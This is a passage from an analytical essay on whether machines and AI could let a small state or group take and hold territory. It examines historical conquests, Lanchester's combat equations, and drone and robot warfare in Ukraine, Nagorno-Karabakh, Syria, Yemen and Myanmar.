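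This dispute is partly about the definition of technology. Sharman thinks logistics and discipline mattered at least as much as superior weapons, but Hoffman counts both as technology. They disagree more seriously about what the alliances prove. Hoffman argues that the Tlaxcalans and others joined Cortés because they could not beat the Aztecs without him, so their choice is evidence of how powerful his weapons were. This seems plausible, but Cortés also needed his allies. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, when he had the same kinds of weapons and far fewer allies.

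Conquerors also lost exclusive use of their weapons fairly quickly. In his history of the fall of the Incas, one of the books Dyck reviews, R. Alan Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

### The East India Company's Indian army

The English East India Company is the closest precedent for a company that conquers and rules a country. It began as a trading business in 1600 under a royal charter, and later charters let it raise troops and wage war. The charters gave it some of the legitimacy that Amodei thinks AI companies lack.

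The East India Company's rise to power in Bengal, then one of the richest parts of India, began at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men, more than two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000. Most of the opposing army never fought, because Clive had made a secret deal with one of its generals, Mir Jafar, to make him ruler. Indian bankers also supported the plot.

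In 1765 the East India Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the money to hire more Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. On the eve of the 1857 rebellion it had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers, while there were only about 40,000 European troops in India. Indian clerks kept most of its records, and Indian landlords and officials collected much of the tax.

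The company was therefore small only if one counts just its British members. The rebellion showed how much it relied on its Indian soldiers. When most of the regiments in its Bengal army mutinied or fell apart, the company lost control of much of northern India. The British won it back with reinforcements from home and with Indian troops who had stayed loyal or newly enlisted, many of them from Punjab. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858.

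### Omdurman and the rule of Sudan

The Battle of Omdurman is perhaps the clearest example of how weapons can make numbers irrelevant. On 2 September 1898, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of an Islamic state that had driven the Egyptians out of Sudan in the 1880s. Kitchener had Maxim machine guns, modern artillery, magazine rifles and gunboats on the Nile. The Khalifa's men charged across open ground. About 10,000 of them died, compared with about 50 on Kitchener's side.

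That result can be explained without disease or clever diplomacy. But Kitchener's army was not small. He had about 25,000 men, half as many as his enemy, and roughly two-thirds of them were Egyptian or Sudanese. In one of the most dangerous moments of the battle, a mostly Sudanese brigade faced a late attack from two directions. Kitchener had also built a railway across the desert to supply the campaign. The Khalifa made Kitchener's victory easier by attacking in daylight over flat ground, where machine guns are most effective. An enemy scattered among villages would have been much harder to defeat in a morning.

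The victory gave Britain and Egypt nominal joint control of Sudan. The Khalifa escaped and fought on for over a year, Darfur kept its own sultan until 1916, and the government was still sending expeditions against the Nuer people in the south in the late 1920s. Very few of the people who ran the country were British. Only about 400 men served in the Sudan Political Service, the elite administrative corps, over more than half a century. Its members relied on Egyptian and Sudanese clerks, local judges and tribal leaders to settle disputes and raise taxes, and on Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers to keep order. Some Sudanese soldiers mutinied in Khartoum in 1924.

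Machine guns had made each of Kitchener's soldiers far deadlier, but they could not collect a tax or judge a quarrel over land.

### Could machines stand in for the allies?

Spain ruled its American empire with few Spaniards and no real army of occupation. According to a note in Hoffman, Spanish America in the 1570s had perhaps 8 to 10 million Native Americans and only about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The Spaniards initially left many local lords in place and used existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so most people went on obeying someone they already knew.

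An actor that wanted to do without such help would need machines for several different jobs. Interpreting is probably the easiest. Cortés relied on an enslaved woman, Malintzin, to speak to the peoples he met, but software can now translate between most major languages. Drones could do some of the fighting, and robots might eventually do the carrying and building. A village headman would be harder to replace, because he knows which families are hiding grain and people follow his orders out of habit. With enough data, software might be able to work out who is hiding grain, but people would not be in the habit of obeying it.

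Local allies who defected from the enemy also changed the balance in a way that machines can't, because each one added a soldier to the invader's side and removed one from the defender's. Suppose an invader with no army faces 100,000 defenders. If 30,000 of them switch sides, he has 30,000 soldiers and the enemy has 70,000. If he instead buys machines worth 30,000 soldiers, the enemy still has 100,000. He would need machines worth about 43,000 soldiers to reach the same ratio.

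On the other hand, human allies had to be rewarded and were sometimes unreliable. The Tlaxcalans received privileges for their help, and the Kaqchikel, a Maya people who fought alongside the Spaniards in Guatemala, later rebelled against them twice. An invader whose machines obeyed only its orders would avoid both problems.

A small force might also use AI to win allies instead of replacing them. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them. An armed group in a divided country could use such advice to work out which factions resent the government, what each would accept and when to approach them. This would need no robots, so it could become possible much sooner than a machine army. But the group would depend on the people it recruited, as Cortés and the East India Company did, and those people could still change their minds.

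## Winning battles with few soldiers

A small state or armed group must first defeat the organised defenders. If machines do its fighting, they can make up for a shortage of soldiers by being better or more numerous than the enemy's soldiers. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester derived equations for how much better a smaller force must be to match a larger one, and military analysts still use them as a starting point.

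### Lanchester's equations

Lanchester imagined two forces shooting at each other until one of them has nobody left. Suppose every unit can see the enemy, aims at one target at a time and switches to another as soon as it has destroyed the first. A side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, let a be the rate at which one of A's units destroys enemy units, and let b be the same rate for one of B's. Then:

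dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive, A wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Numbers matter so much because a larger force does more damage and also gives the enemy more targets. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force destroys the smaller one and loses only about 268 soldiers. For 1,000 units to match 10,000, each has to be 100 times as effective. Effectiveness includes protection, so units that kill ten times as fast and are ten times as hard to kill would be enough. At Omdurman, the Khalifa had twice as many men as Kitchener, so Kitchener's soldiers only had to be four times as effective, and machine guns gave them a far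 larger advantage.

A small force does better when neither side can aim. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force in that area also gives the enemy more to hit, so each side's losses depend on the sizes of both forces: dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB. The quantity aA − bB stays constant, so a force's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, not its numbers squared. Under this linear law, 1,000 units match 10,000 if each is only 10 times as effective. The same arithmetic applies to a series of duels, such as a fight in a narrow pass where only the people at the front can reach each other.

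A small force can also fight a larger one group by group. If 1,000 units fight 10,000 opponents in ten separate groups of 1,000, beating each group before the next arrives, they need to be only about 10 times as effective as their opponents, even under the square law. Better information about the enemy's location could therefore help a small actor as much as better weapons.

### Numbers from factories

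A movement with 1,000 fighters can't put 10,000 people into a battle, however rich it is. Machines could make up the difference if the movement could build or buy enough of them, replace the ones it loses and run them without a pilot for each. The size of its force would then depend on how many machines could be produced rather than how many people it had.

The defenders can buy machines too. If they spend ten times as much on the same model, they get ten times as many, and the small actor again needs machines that are 100 times as effective to match them. Under the square law, having less money is now as great a disadvantage as having fewer soldiers used to be. The law also favors cheaper machines over better ones. On a fixed budget, halving the price of a machine doubles the number a force can buy and quadruples its fighting strength, while doubling each machine's effectiveness only doubles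 fighting strength.

Machines add their full strength to a force only if they can all fight at the same time. If each machine needs its own pilot, a force with 10,000 machines and 1,000 pilots can use only 1,000 machines at once. The other 9,000 are replacements, which only let the force keep fighting for longer.

Another reason the equations fit many of the drones in Ukraine badly is that these drones blow up when they hit something. A soldier who destroys a target moves on to the next, but an exploding drone can be used only once, like a shell. If each drone has a 15% chance of hitting, 1,000 drones will destroy about 150 targets and 2,000 will destroy about 300. Doubling the number of drones therefore doubles the damage rather than quadrupling it, unless the extra drones also overwhelm the enemy's defences.

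Lanchester's model leaves out terrain, surprise, supply and fear. Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before everyone is dead, so a small force may win by frightening an enemy it couldn't destroy. The model also holds effectiveness constant, which is a poor assumption for drones because a new jammer could disable thousands of identical machines in an afternoon. When the military analysts Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the equations to daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, none of the basic versions matched particularly well. The factors of 10 and 100 help show how much depends on the kind of fighting, but they can't be used to predict who would win a particular war.

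### Robot assaults in Ukraine

Ukraine has tried harder than any other country to replace infantry with machines, because its army is badly short of soldiers. Most reports of robot assaults come from the Ukrainian or Russian army, and they usually describe the capture or destruction of a single trench or building.

The first well-documented attempt took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. Ukrainian forces sent in dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, considered it Ukraine's first ground attack to use such machines instead of infantry. The attack destroyed the Russian positions, but people controlled the robots remotely,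 according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. The surviving machines then drove back behind Ukrainian lines, and nobody occupied the ground.

In summer 2025, also in the Kharkiv region, several remote-controlled robots loaded with explosives approached a trench that Ukrainian soldiers had died trying to storm. Deccan Herald reported in April 2026 that an aerial drone dropped a bomb and one robot exploded while the others stayed nearby. With their position destroyed, two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

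President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had for the first time taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, he said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. It is unclear which operation he meant. Deccan Herald linked his remarks to the previous summer's attack, in which the robots drove over grass, but Zee News' *When robots went to war* described an operation in snow and noted that Zelensky had not named the mission. According to Zee News, soldiers later reached the position and took control of it. The claim to be first is also doubtful because of the earlier assault at Lyptsi, unless only assaults that ended in a capture count.

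Perhaps the largest assault with ground robots took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, and it seems to have failed. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), a Russian military channel claimed in early November that Ukraine had sent 28 ground robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. Russian reconnaissance reportedly spotted them, and Russian drones stopped the attack. As of 6 November, Ukraine's command had not confirmed the number of robots or the outcome. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots") reported that no Ukrainian infantry took part, but Defence24 considered that an open question. The military journalist David Axe, in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), thinks one defeat makes little difference, because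 Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. However, Russia can also build more drones to stop later attacks.

Statistics on robot missions can make this kind of fighting seem more common than it is. Deccan Herald, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, reported more than 9,000 front-line missions in March 2026 by ground robots equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons, up from 2,900 in November. According to the same article, ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The Decoder reported more than 22,000 missions for the first three months of 2026. If the 9,000 were all of March's missions, that leaves about 6,500 a month for January and February, which fits a steady rise from November's 2,900. The 9,000 therefore probably includes many supply runs. Supply is certainly the larger job overall, since by October the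 ministry had recorded nearly 168,000 logistics missions by ground robots in its planning software.

Robots have achieved more as part of larger operations. Ukraine's Third Army Corps ran a counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi in the northern Donetsk region from May to October 2026. The corps' commander claims that it retook 277 square kilometres. TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* reported that robots and their operators handled about 60% of the corps' mine clearance. On one set of routes, they did work that would have taken two full companies of engineers several days. The corps also had infantry, drone crews and electronic-warfare units, which jam the enemy's signals. Even with these forces, the claimed gain was less than 0.05% of Ukraine's territory.

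### How much the drones do by themselves

AI already makes small drones much more effective. Most commonly, an operator picks a target on the video feed and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. CSIS reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. According to The Decoder, one company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

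CSIS sums up the improvement as a factor of three or four, though its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8. Its figures rest largely on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, who may favour their own equipment. A force of 1,000 fighting 10,000 needs a factor of 10 under the linear law and 100 under the square law, so even a factor of 8 is too small. The advantage also shrinks when the enemy gets similar guidance, as Russia has.

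AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article also forecast a twelve-fold increase in killing power. That looks too high, because if half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the whole fleet destroys only 2.5 times as many targets.

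Ukraine aims to remove its soldiers from direct combat and replace them with autonomous systems, but fully autonomous weapons were not yet on the battlefield when CSIS published its findings in March 2025. Software could recognise a tank or fly without GPS, but it did not usually find, choose and attack a target independently, and people made the decision to attack. Swarms whose members communicate and make decisions together had only reached small experiments.

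A year later, Bondar concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones also seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on each other. This evidence is indirect but fairly strong, since a pilot can't direct a drone that has no control link. Bondar adds that Russia kept using the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. An actor that hoped to govern those civilians would have more reason to worry about such mistakes.

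She is more sceptical of Russian claims about swarms. Since 2021, the manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted a jet that would direct ten smaller drones, but she found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and by 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Manufacturers' claims about autonomy are therefore poor evidence of what a buyer would get.

### The people behind the machines

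*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, BBC Science Focus, September 2026) describes a fight in which three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya. No Ukrainian troops were needed nearby. If each machine had its own operator, the attack took as many people as it killed. The operators were in little danger, which matters a lot to an army that is running out of soldiers. But machines that each need an operator are less help to a small state or armed group that has few people to begin with.

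Operators need other people to plan each mission, repair the machines, move them to the front and maintain the radio relays. According to Bondar, Russia expects to need a million specialists in uncrewed aircraft by 2030, including civilian workers as well as the army. CSIS reports that AI can reduce some of this labour, replacing 99% of the human work in analysing intercepted messages and sound recordings. The Decoder cautions that this figure comes from a manufacturer and that nobody has checked it independently.

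Small forces also depend on their suppliers. Noone credits much of the recent progress in armed ground robots to Starlink, the satellite internet service, which holds a connection for longer than ordinary radio and is harder to jam. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, and it could do the same to an armed group or a minor state. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from companies based in the United States. The parts reached Russia despite sanctions, so a determined buyer can get them, but most small actors don't have Russia's smuggling networks.

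Soldiers still have to hold the ground that robots take. Deccan Herald reported that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them. Machines rarely clear a trench, and when they do, soldiers must move in to occupy it, or at least to change the batteries. Full autonomy would remove the need for a pilot and a radio link, but those soldiers would still be needed. Ground robots are also harder to automate than aircraft. Noone notes that even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up land between the two armies.

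### Will machines displace the infantry?

The best evidence that small forces will be able to win battles is how few soldiers now hold parts of Ukraine's front. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, written for Defense News, Livingstone (2026) reported that in some sectors at most 12 fighters defend 5 to 10 kilometres, far fewer than NATO planned for during the Cold War. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery do much of the remaining defensive work. Ukraine's defence minister put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers per square kilometre and wants to raise them above 200, which he thinks would make further Russian advances impossible.

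Those 12 fighters belong to an army of several hundred thousand, including the drone crews and gunners who make such a thin line possible. Ukraine uses so few infantry out of necessity. Livingstone cites estimates that the army is 300,000 people short, and about 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave. The thin line also has gaps, which is how the Russian squad near Dobropillya got behind it.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies land warfare, thinks that new weapons change battles much less than people expect. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that by the First World War, firepower had already made it deadly to move in the open. Armies learned to survive by dispersing, using cover, firing to pin the enemy down while others advanced, and holding reserves well behind the front. Each new generation of weapons has done relatively little damage to forces that did this well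 and terrible damage to those that did it badly. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, "Back in the Trenches", Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine, pointing out that attacks there succeeded against shallow, poorly prepared defences and failed against deep, well-prepared ones, much as they had in the world wars.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It found that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. It rejected the claims that drones eliminate close combat and that they narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. Some Ukrainian officers would partly agree. One spokesman told Deccan Herald that nothing fundamentally new had appeared in ground robots and that success still depended on how well the commander, staff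 and operators were trained.

Both studies predate the mass use of AI guidance and armed ground robots, which could have larger effects than the studies found. They also examine how new weapons perform when skilled forces fight each other. If skill decides battles, a small actor can't win just by buying weapons, and an untrained group with excellent drones would probably lose. AI could weaken this objection if it also supplied the skill, by planning an attack and coordinating thousands of machines better than a professional staff could. No army has shown this in combat. For now, Biddle's view fits the record better on taking ground, since robots have captured isolated positions but soldiers have had to hold them. In defence, however, the thinly held front is good evidence that machines can replace much of the infantry.

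### When both sides buy more machines

Whether cheap drones make attack easier for a small actor may depend on how many drones there are. The offence–defence balance is the cost of taking something by force compared with the cost of protecting it. Most earlier work treated this balance as a fixed feature of a period's technology, but *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how it changes when both sides invest more in the same technology.

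In their model of an invasion, the defender has to guard several points along a border. It doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few. Only so many troops can be useful in one place, and defenders have cover, so the attacker must outnumber the defender at the point of attack to break through.

The main example has ten possible points of attack, and the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at the point it attacks. Suppose each side has 1,000 troops and at most 1,000 can fight at one point. The attacker sends all its troops to a single point, where they meet 100 defenders. It loses 200 troops, and the other 800 get through. The table shows the results as both armies grow equally.

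| Troops on each side | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defence, until the defender has enough troops to fill them. Once 500 defenders stand at every point, no attacking army is large enough, because it would need more than 1,000 troops in one place, which is more than can fit. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost. Germany went around it in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, the defence might have held.

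In the model, an army of 1,000 facing 4,000 defenders can still get 200 troops through. Those troops wouldn't necessarily win, though, and could easily end up like the squad near Dobropillya once behind enemy lines. The model also covers only a single round of fighting, without reinforcements.

When both sides add weapons, the defender doesn't always end up better off. Suppose ten missiles attack a ship, which fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. With 20 missiles and 40 interceptors, five get through, and a ship that could survive two or three hits might not survive five. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate closely and attack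 several incoming drones in turn. The researchers therefore think it plausible, but far from certain, that growing swarms will first help attackers and then defenders.

They find the same pattern in hacking, which matters to an outsider that wants to take control of a state's drones. Suppose a system has ten unknown flaws, and the attacker and defender each find five at random. On average, the attacker has 2.5 flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If AI lets both sides find all ten, the attacker has none. A defender that has the same tools and consistently fixes the flaws it finds could therefore end up safer than before, though it might go through a dangerous period first.

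In each case, the defender is safe only if it can afford to cover nearly everything. A rich country might fill its border with cheap drones and sensors within a few years. A poor country with a long border might stay at a level of coverage where extra machines help the attacker, and an invader with a modest force would have its best chance against such a country.

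## Small states and armed groups that took ground with drones

Since 2020, a small state and several armed groups have taken territory with the help of drones. These wars are the closest real cases to the seizures that the concentration-of-power argument predicts, but they support the argument only if the drones did work that would otherwise have taken many more soldiers. If the drones mostly helped forces that already had thousands of fighters, outside sponsors and a weak opponent, the cases are weak evidence of what a few people could do.

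### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but ethnic Armenians had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) report that its Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed around 60 air defence systems in the opening phase. European Security & Defence (2021), a trade magazine, used strike videos to put the losses from drones at up to 185 tanks, 182 artillery guns and 45 air defence systems. The two counts of air defences don't match, and Azerbaijan had an interest in releasing impressive footage. But Thomas de Waal, a writer on the Caucasus quoted in Gulf News' *Azerbaijan's drones owned the battlefield in Nagorno-Karabakh*, also thought that Armenia had lost about a third of its tanks, and he called this a critical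 factor in the loss of territory.

Azerbaijan is a small state, but it was stronger than Armenia. In 2000 the two countries spent about the same on defence. By 2020 Azerbaijan had grown rich on natural gas and was spending $2.2 billion a year to Armenia's $638 million. It also had roughly 67,000 active soldiers to Armenia's 45,000.

Azerbaijan also had a powerful sponsor in Turkey, which supplied armed drones, electronic-warfare units and trained operators. Some sources claim that Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Turkey transported Syrian mercenaries to the front, and about 143 of them had died by mid-October. Israeli manufacturers supplied Azerbaijan with 36 reconnaissance drones and about 240 loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target.

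Infantry took the ground. The decisive battle was for Shusha, a town on high ground above the regional capital. According to Calcara and colleagues, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought about 2,000 defenders in the streets. Fog prevented the drones from attacking the defenders' tanks. The attackers won on foot, with rocket-propelled grenades and artillery support. The drones probably helped indirectly, since the defenders had already lost much of their equipment.

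Armenia accepted a truce once Shusha fell. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, the deal included large territorial concessions and the deployment of about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers.

### The one-day war of 2023

The truce left part of the region, including its capital, under Armenian control. In December 2022 Azerbaijan began to block the only road connecting the region to Armenia. When Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September 2023, the local authorities surrendered within about a day. They were short of food and fuel, Armenia sent no troops, and the Russian peacekeepers did not stop the offensive. Azerbaijan used drones again, but it would very likely have won without them, because it had surrounded a much smaller force that had no allies willing to fight.

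Azerbaijan has kept the territory. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, almost the entire population, fled within days, so Azerbaijan did not have to rule the people who had fought it. Armenia called this ethnic cleansing, and Azerbaijan denied that it had forced anyone to leave. Either way, the case provides almost no evidence about whether drones would help a small force control a hostile population.

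### Did drones win the war?

Drones did very well in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, but air defences had shot down some of the same models in Libya and Syria. Calcara and colleagues therefore argue that something other than the drones must explain their success in Nagorno-Karabakh. They disagree with some analysts who concluded from the war that drones had made tanks obsolete and that small countries could now buy military power cheaply.

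Calcara and colleagues argue that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, and that Armenia was bad at both. Most of its air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and they were poorly linked. Its troops moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight. Azerbaijan's forces were much better at finding, deceiving and jamming their opponents. Late in the war, Armenia brought in more modern jammers and missiles, which worked but were too few to change the outcome. Calcara and colleagues conclude that the drones were "a significant force multiplier" for an army that already had artillery, aircraft and skilled troops.

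Armenia's choices also support their view that drones don't help weak countries catch up with strong ones. Armenia had a modest drone fleet, mostly for reconnaissance, and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. If drones were a cheap substitute for an army, Armenia would be expected to have bought a lot of them.

The study's main limit is that it covers only large drones, weighing more than 600 kg. Kunertova (2023), in *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones*, agrees that these are fragile when neither side controls the sky, and notes that one Turkish model costs about $2 million. But she argues that armies had not yet found an effective defence against small drones, which cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) goes further, claiming that cheap precision weapons have let many states and armed groups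 sharply narrow the gap with the world's leading militaries.

Still, sceptics rightly point out that destroying things is only part of conquest. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, the military writer Amos Fox considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they can't take ground, hold it, seal borders or protect a population. "Irrelevant" seems too strong for a weapon that may have destroyed a third of a country's tanks, but he is right that drones can't hold ground.

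*The drone revolution?*, an academic reply to Calcara and colleagues, argues that how much drones matter depends on the kind of war. In a conventional war such as Ukraine's, both sides use everything they have, so no single weapon decides the result. Drones can be the main reason one side wins a civil war or a foreign intervention, because there are fewer weapons on the battlefield, the government is often weak, and an outside power may not care enough to keep fighting.

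If that is right, armed groups should benefit more than small states. However, one of the paper's examples suggests the opposite. In 2021 rebels from Ethiopia's Tigray region advanced to about 80 miles from the capital. The government then obtained large armed drones, which destroyed rebel forces and supply lines, and the rebels retreated to their home region. The drones were not the only cause of the retreat, because the government had also recruited huge numbers of new soldiers. Still, a weak government can usually buy large drones more easily than the rebels fighting it can.

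### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's march on Damascus

The most successful armed group to use drones is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist movement that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. It launched its offensive on 27 November 2024 and took Damascus on 8 December. *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* (Dass, 2024) describes a specialised drone unit that had been experimenting for ten years. At its peak, the unit carried out up to 20 strikes a day, hitting tanks, artillery and groups of troops, and reportedly killing several senior commanders. It also dropped leaflets encouraging people to defect.

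HTS had a large fighting force, not just a small band of drone pilots. *Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and allied groups*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 fighters for HTS alone. Other groups joined the offensive, including factions of the Turkish-backed Syrian National Army (SNA). EUAA's *Syrian National Army (SNA)* gives estimates of 30,000 to more than 80,000 fighters for the whole SNA, and cites a report that the SNA played a decisive role.

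HTS also had territory to work from. According to *Syrian Rebels Take Over Aleppo* (Nowacka, 2024), opposition forces held about 37% of Syria before the offensive, including the 26% of the country held by Kurdish-led forces. HTS and the Turkish-backed groups therefore held about a tenth of the country. Tollast (2024), a journalist at The National, describes HTS's region as a kind of state where it built an organised army with captured weapons and foreign supplies. The drone unit made many of its own aircraft there, using imported parts.

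Twenty strikes a day for twelve days is 240 strikes, too few to explain the collapse of Assad's government, whose army had well over 100,000 soldiers on paper. Many of them were badly paid and left without much of a fight. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had fought for Assad. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, attributes the rapid advance mainly to the group's professional training and the regime's weakness, with drones in an important supporting role. This seems right. A drone attack on a military academy in Homs in October 2023, widely attributed to HTS, killed more than 100 people but gained no territory. HTS captured the city only when its fighters entered it fourteen months later.

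EUAA cites an assessment by the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, that the victorious offensive had stretched HTS thin and left it urgently needing more personnel. HTS's leader became Syria's president in January 2025. His government faced an uprising on the coast that March, during which armed men, many of them on the government's side, killed large numbers of civilians. In July it fought Druze militias in the south. At the end of 2025 the government still held Damascus and most large cities, but not the whole country.

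### The Houthis on land and at sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014 with thousands of fighters and the help of army units loyal to a former president. The group's first recorded use of a drone was in December 2015, so drones had no part in its largest conquest.

Drones may have helped the Houthis keep the territory they had taken. Saudi Arabia intervened in 2015 to restore Yemen's government, and over the next seven years the Houthis hit the kingdom with about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks and more than 350 drone strikes. The two sides agreed to a truce in 2022, and Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran the following year. *The drone revolution?* calls the drones a "magic bullet" that forced this change, citing reports that the Saudis made the deal with Iran mainly to stop further attacks.

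It is reasonable to claim that the attacks worked, but less certain that drones deserve the credit. Over the whole period, missile and rocket attacks were almost three times as common as drone attacks, although drones made up nearly 90% of the attacks by 2022. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran itself for the most damaging attack, on Saudi oil facilities in 2019. According to the paper, the Houthis relied on Iran for key equipment, and it is hard to know whether a group without a state sponsor could have done the same.

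The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. They used missiles, aerial drones and uncrewed boats against more than 100 merchant ships, and had sunk four by July 2025. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and traffic through the Suez Canal roughly halved. American and British air strikes did not end the campaign, although in May 2025 the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships.

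The Houthis, who had no real navy, closed one of the world's main trade routes to many of its users, but they did not control the sea. They could not protect their own shipping there or keep warships out. Some shipping agents reportedly paid them for safe passage, though UN investigators could not verify this. If the reports are true, a group can sometimes make money from a place it doesn't hold. The only ship the Houthis captured and kept was the *Galaxy Leader*, which armed men took by landing on its deck from a helicopter.

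The Houthis also have many fighters. UN experts estimated in 2024 that they had about 350,000, including poorly trained recruits. Drones and missiles let the group reach targets hundreds of kilometres away, which no number of infantry could have done, but infantry held the coast from which the group launched these weapons.

### Myanmar's rebels lose their advantage

In *How Myanmar's war became the world's second biggest drone fight*, Arnold argues that Myanmar shows how armed forces can use simple, inexpensive drones on a large scale. In October 2023, three ethnic armed groups attacked the army in the north-east, near the Chinese border. Their fighters used commercial drones to bomb outposts, often before an infantry assault, and took dozens of towns. In August 2024 they captured Lashio, becoming the first rebels in Myanmar to take the headquarters of one of the army's regional commands.

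These groups had thousands of experienced fighters, and their opponent was fighting on many fronts. Drones partly made up for the groups' lack of an air force but did not replace fighters. China apparently tolerated the offensive at first, in part because the groups promised to shut down online scam centres that targeted Chinese citizens.

The rebels lost much of what they had gained. The army bought large numbers of drones and jammers, mainly from China, and began conscription in 2024. China closed border crossings and pressed the rebels to stop. In April 2025 the group that held Lashio returned it to the army under Chinese mediation, without a battle. The army retook the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw that October, and another of the groups then agreed to withdraw from Mogok, the centre of Myanmar's ruby mines. Arnold considers drones useful to China because they let it influence the war with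 little involvement and plausible deniability.

The third group, the Arakan Army, did better. At the end of 2025 it still held most of Rakhine State, in the west. It had tens of thousands of fighters and recruited from a population that largely supported it.

Myanmar is the clearest case of an armed group losing its advantage as the technology spread. The rebels were ahead in cheap drones for about a year, until the government, which had more money, bought the same technology and better defences against it. A small actor that takes territory with commercial equipment may have only a short time to find another way to keep it.

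### How much of this was AI?

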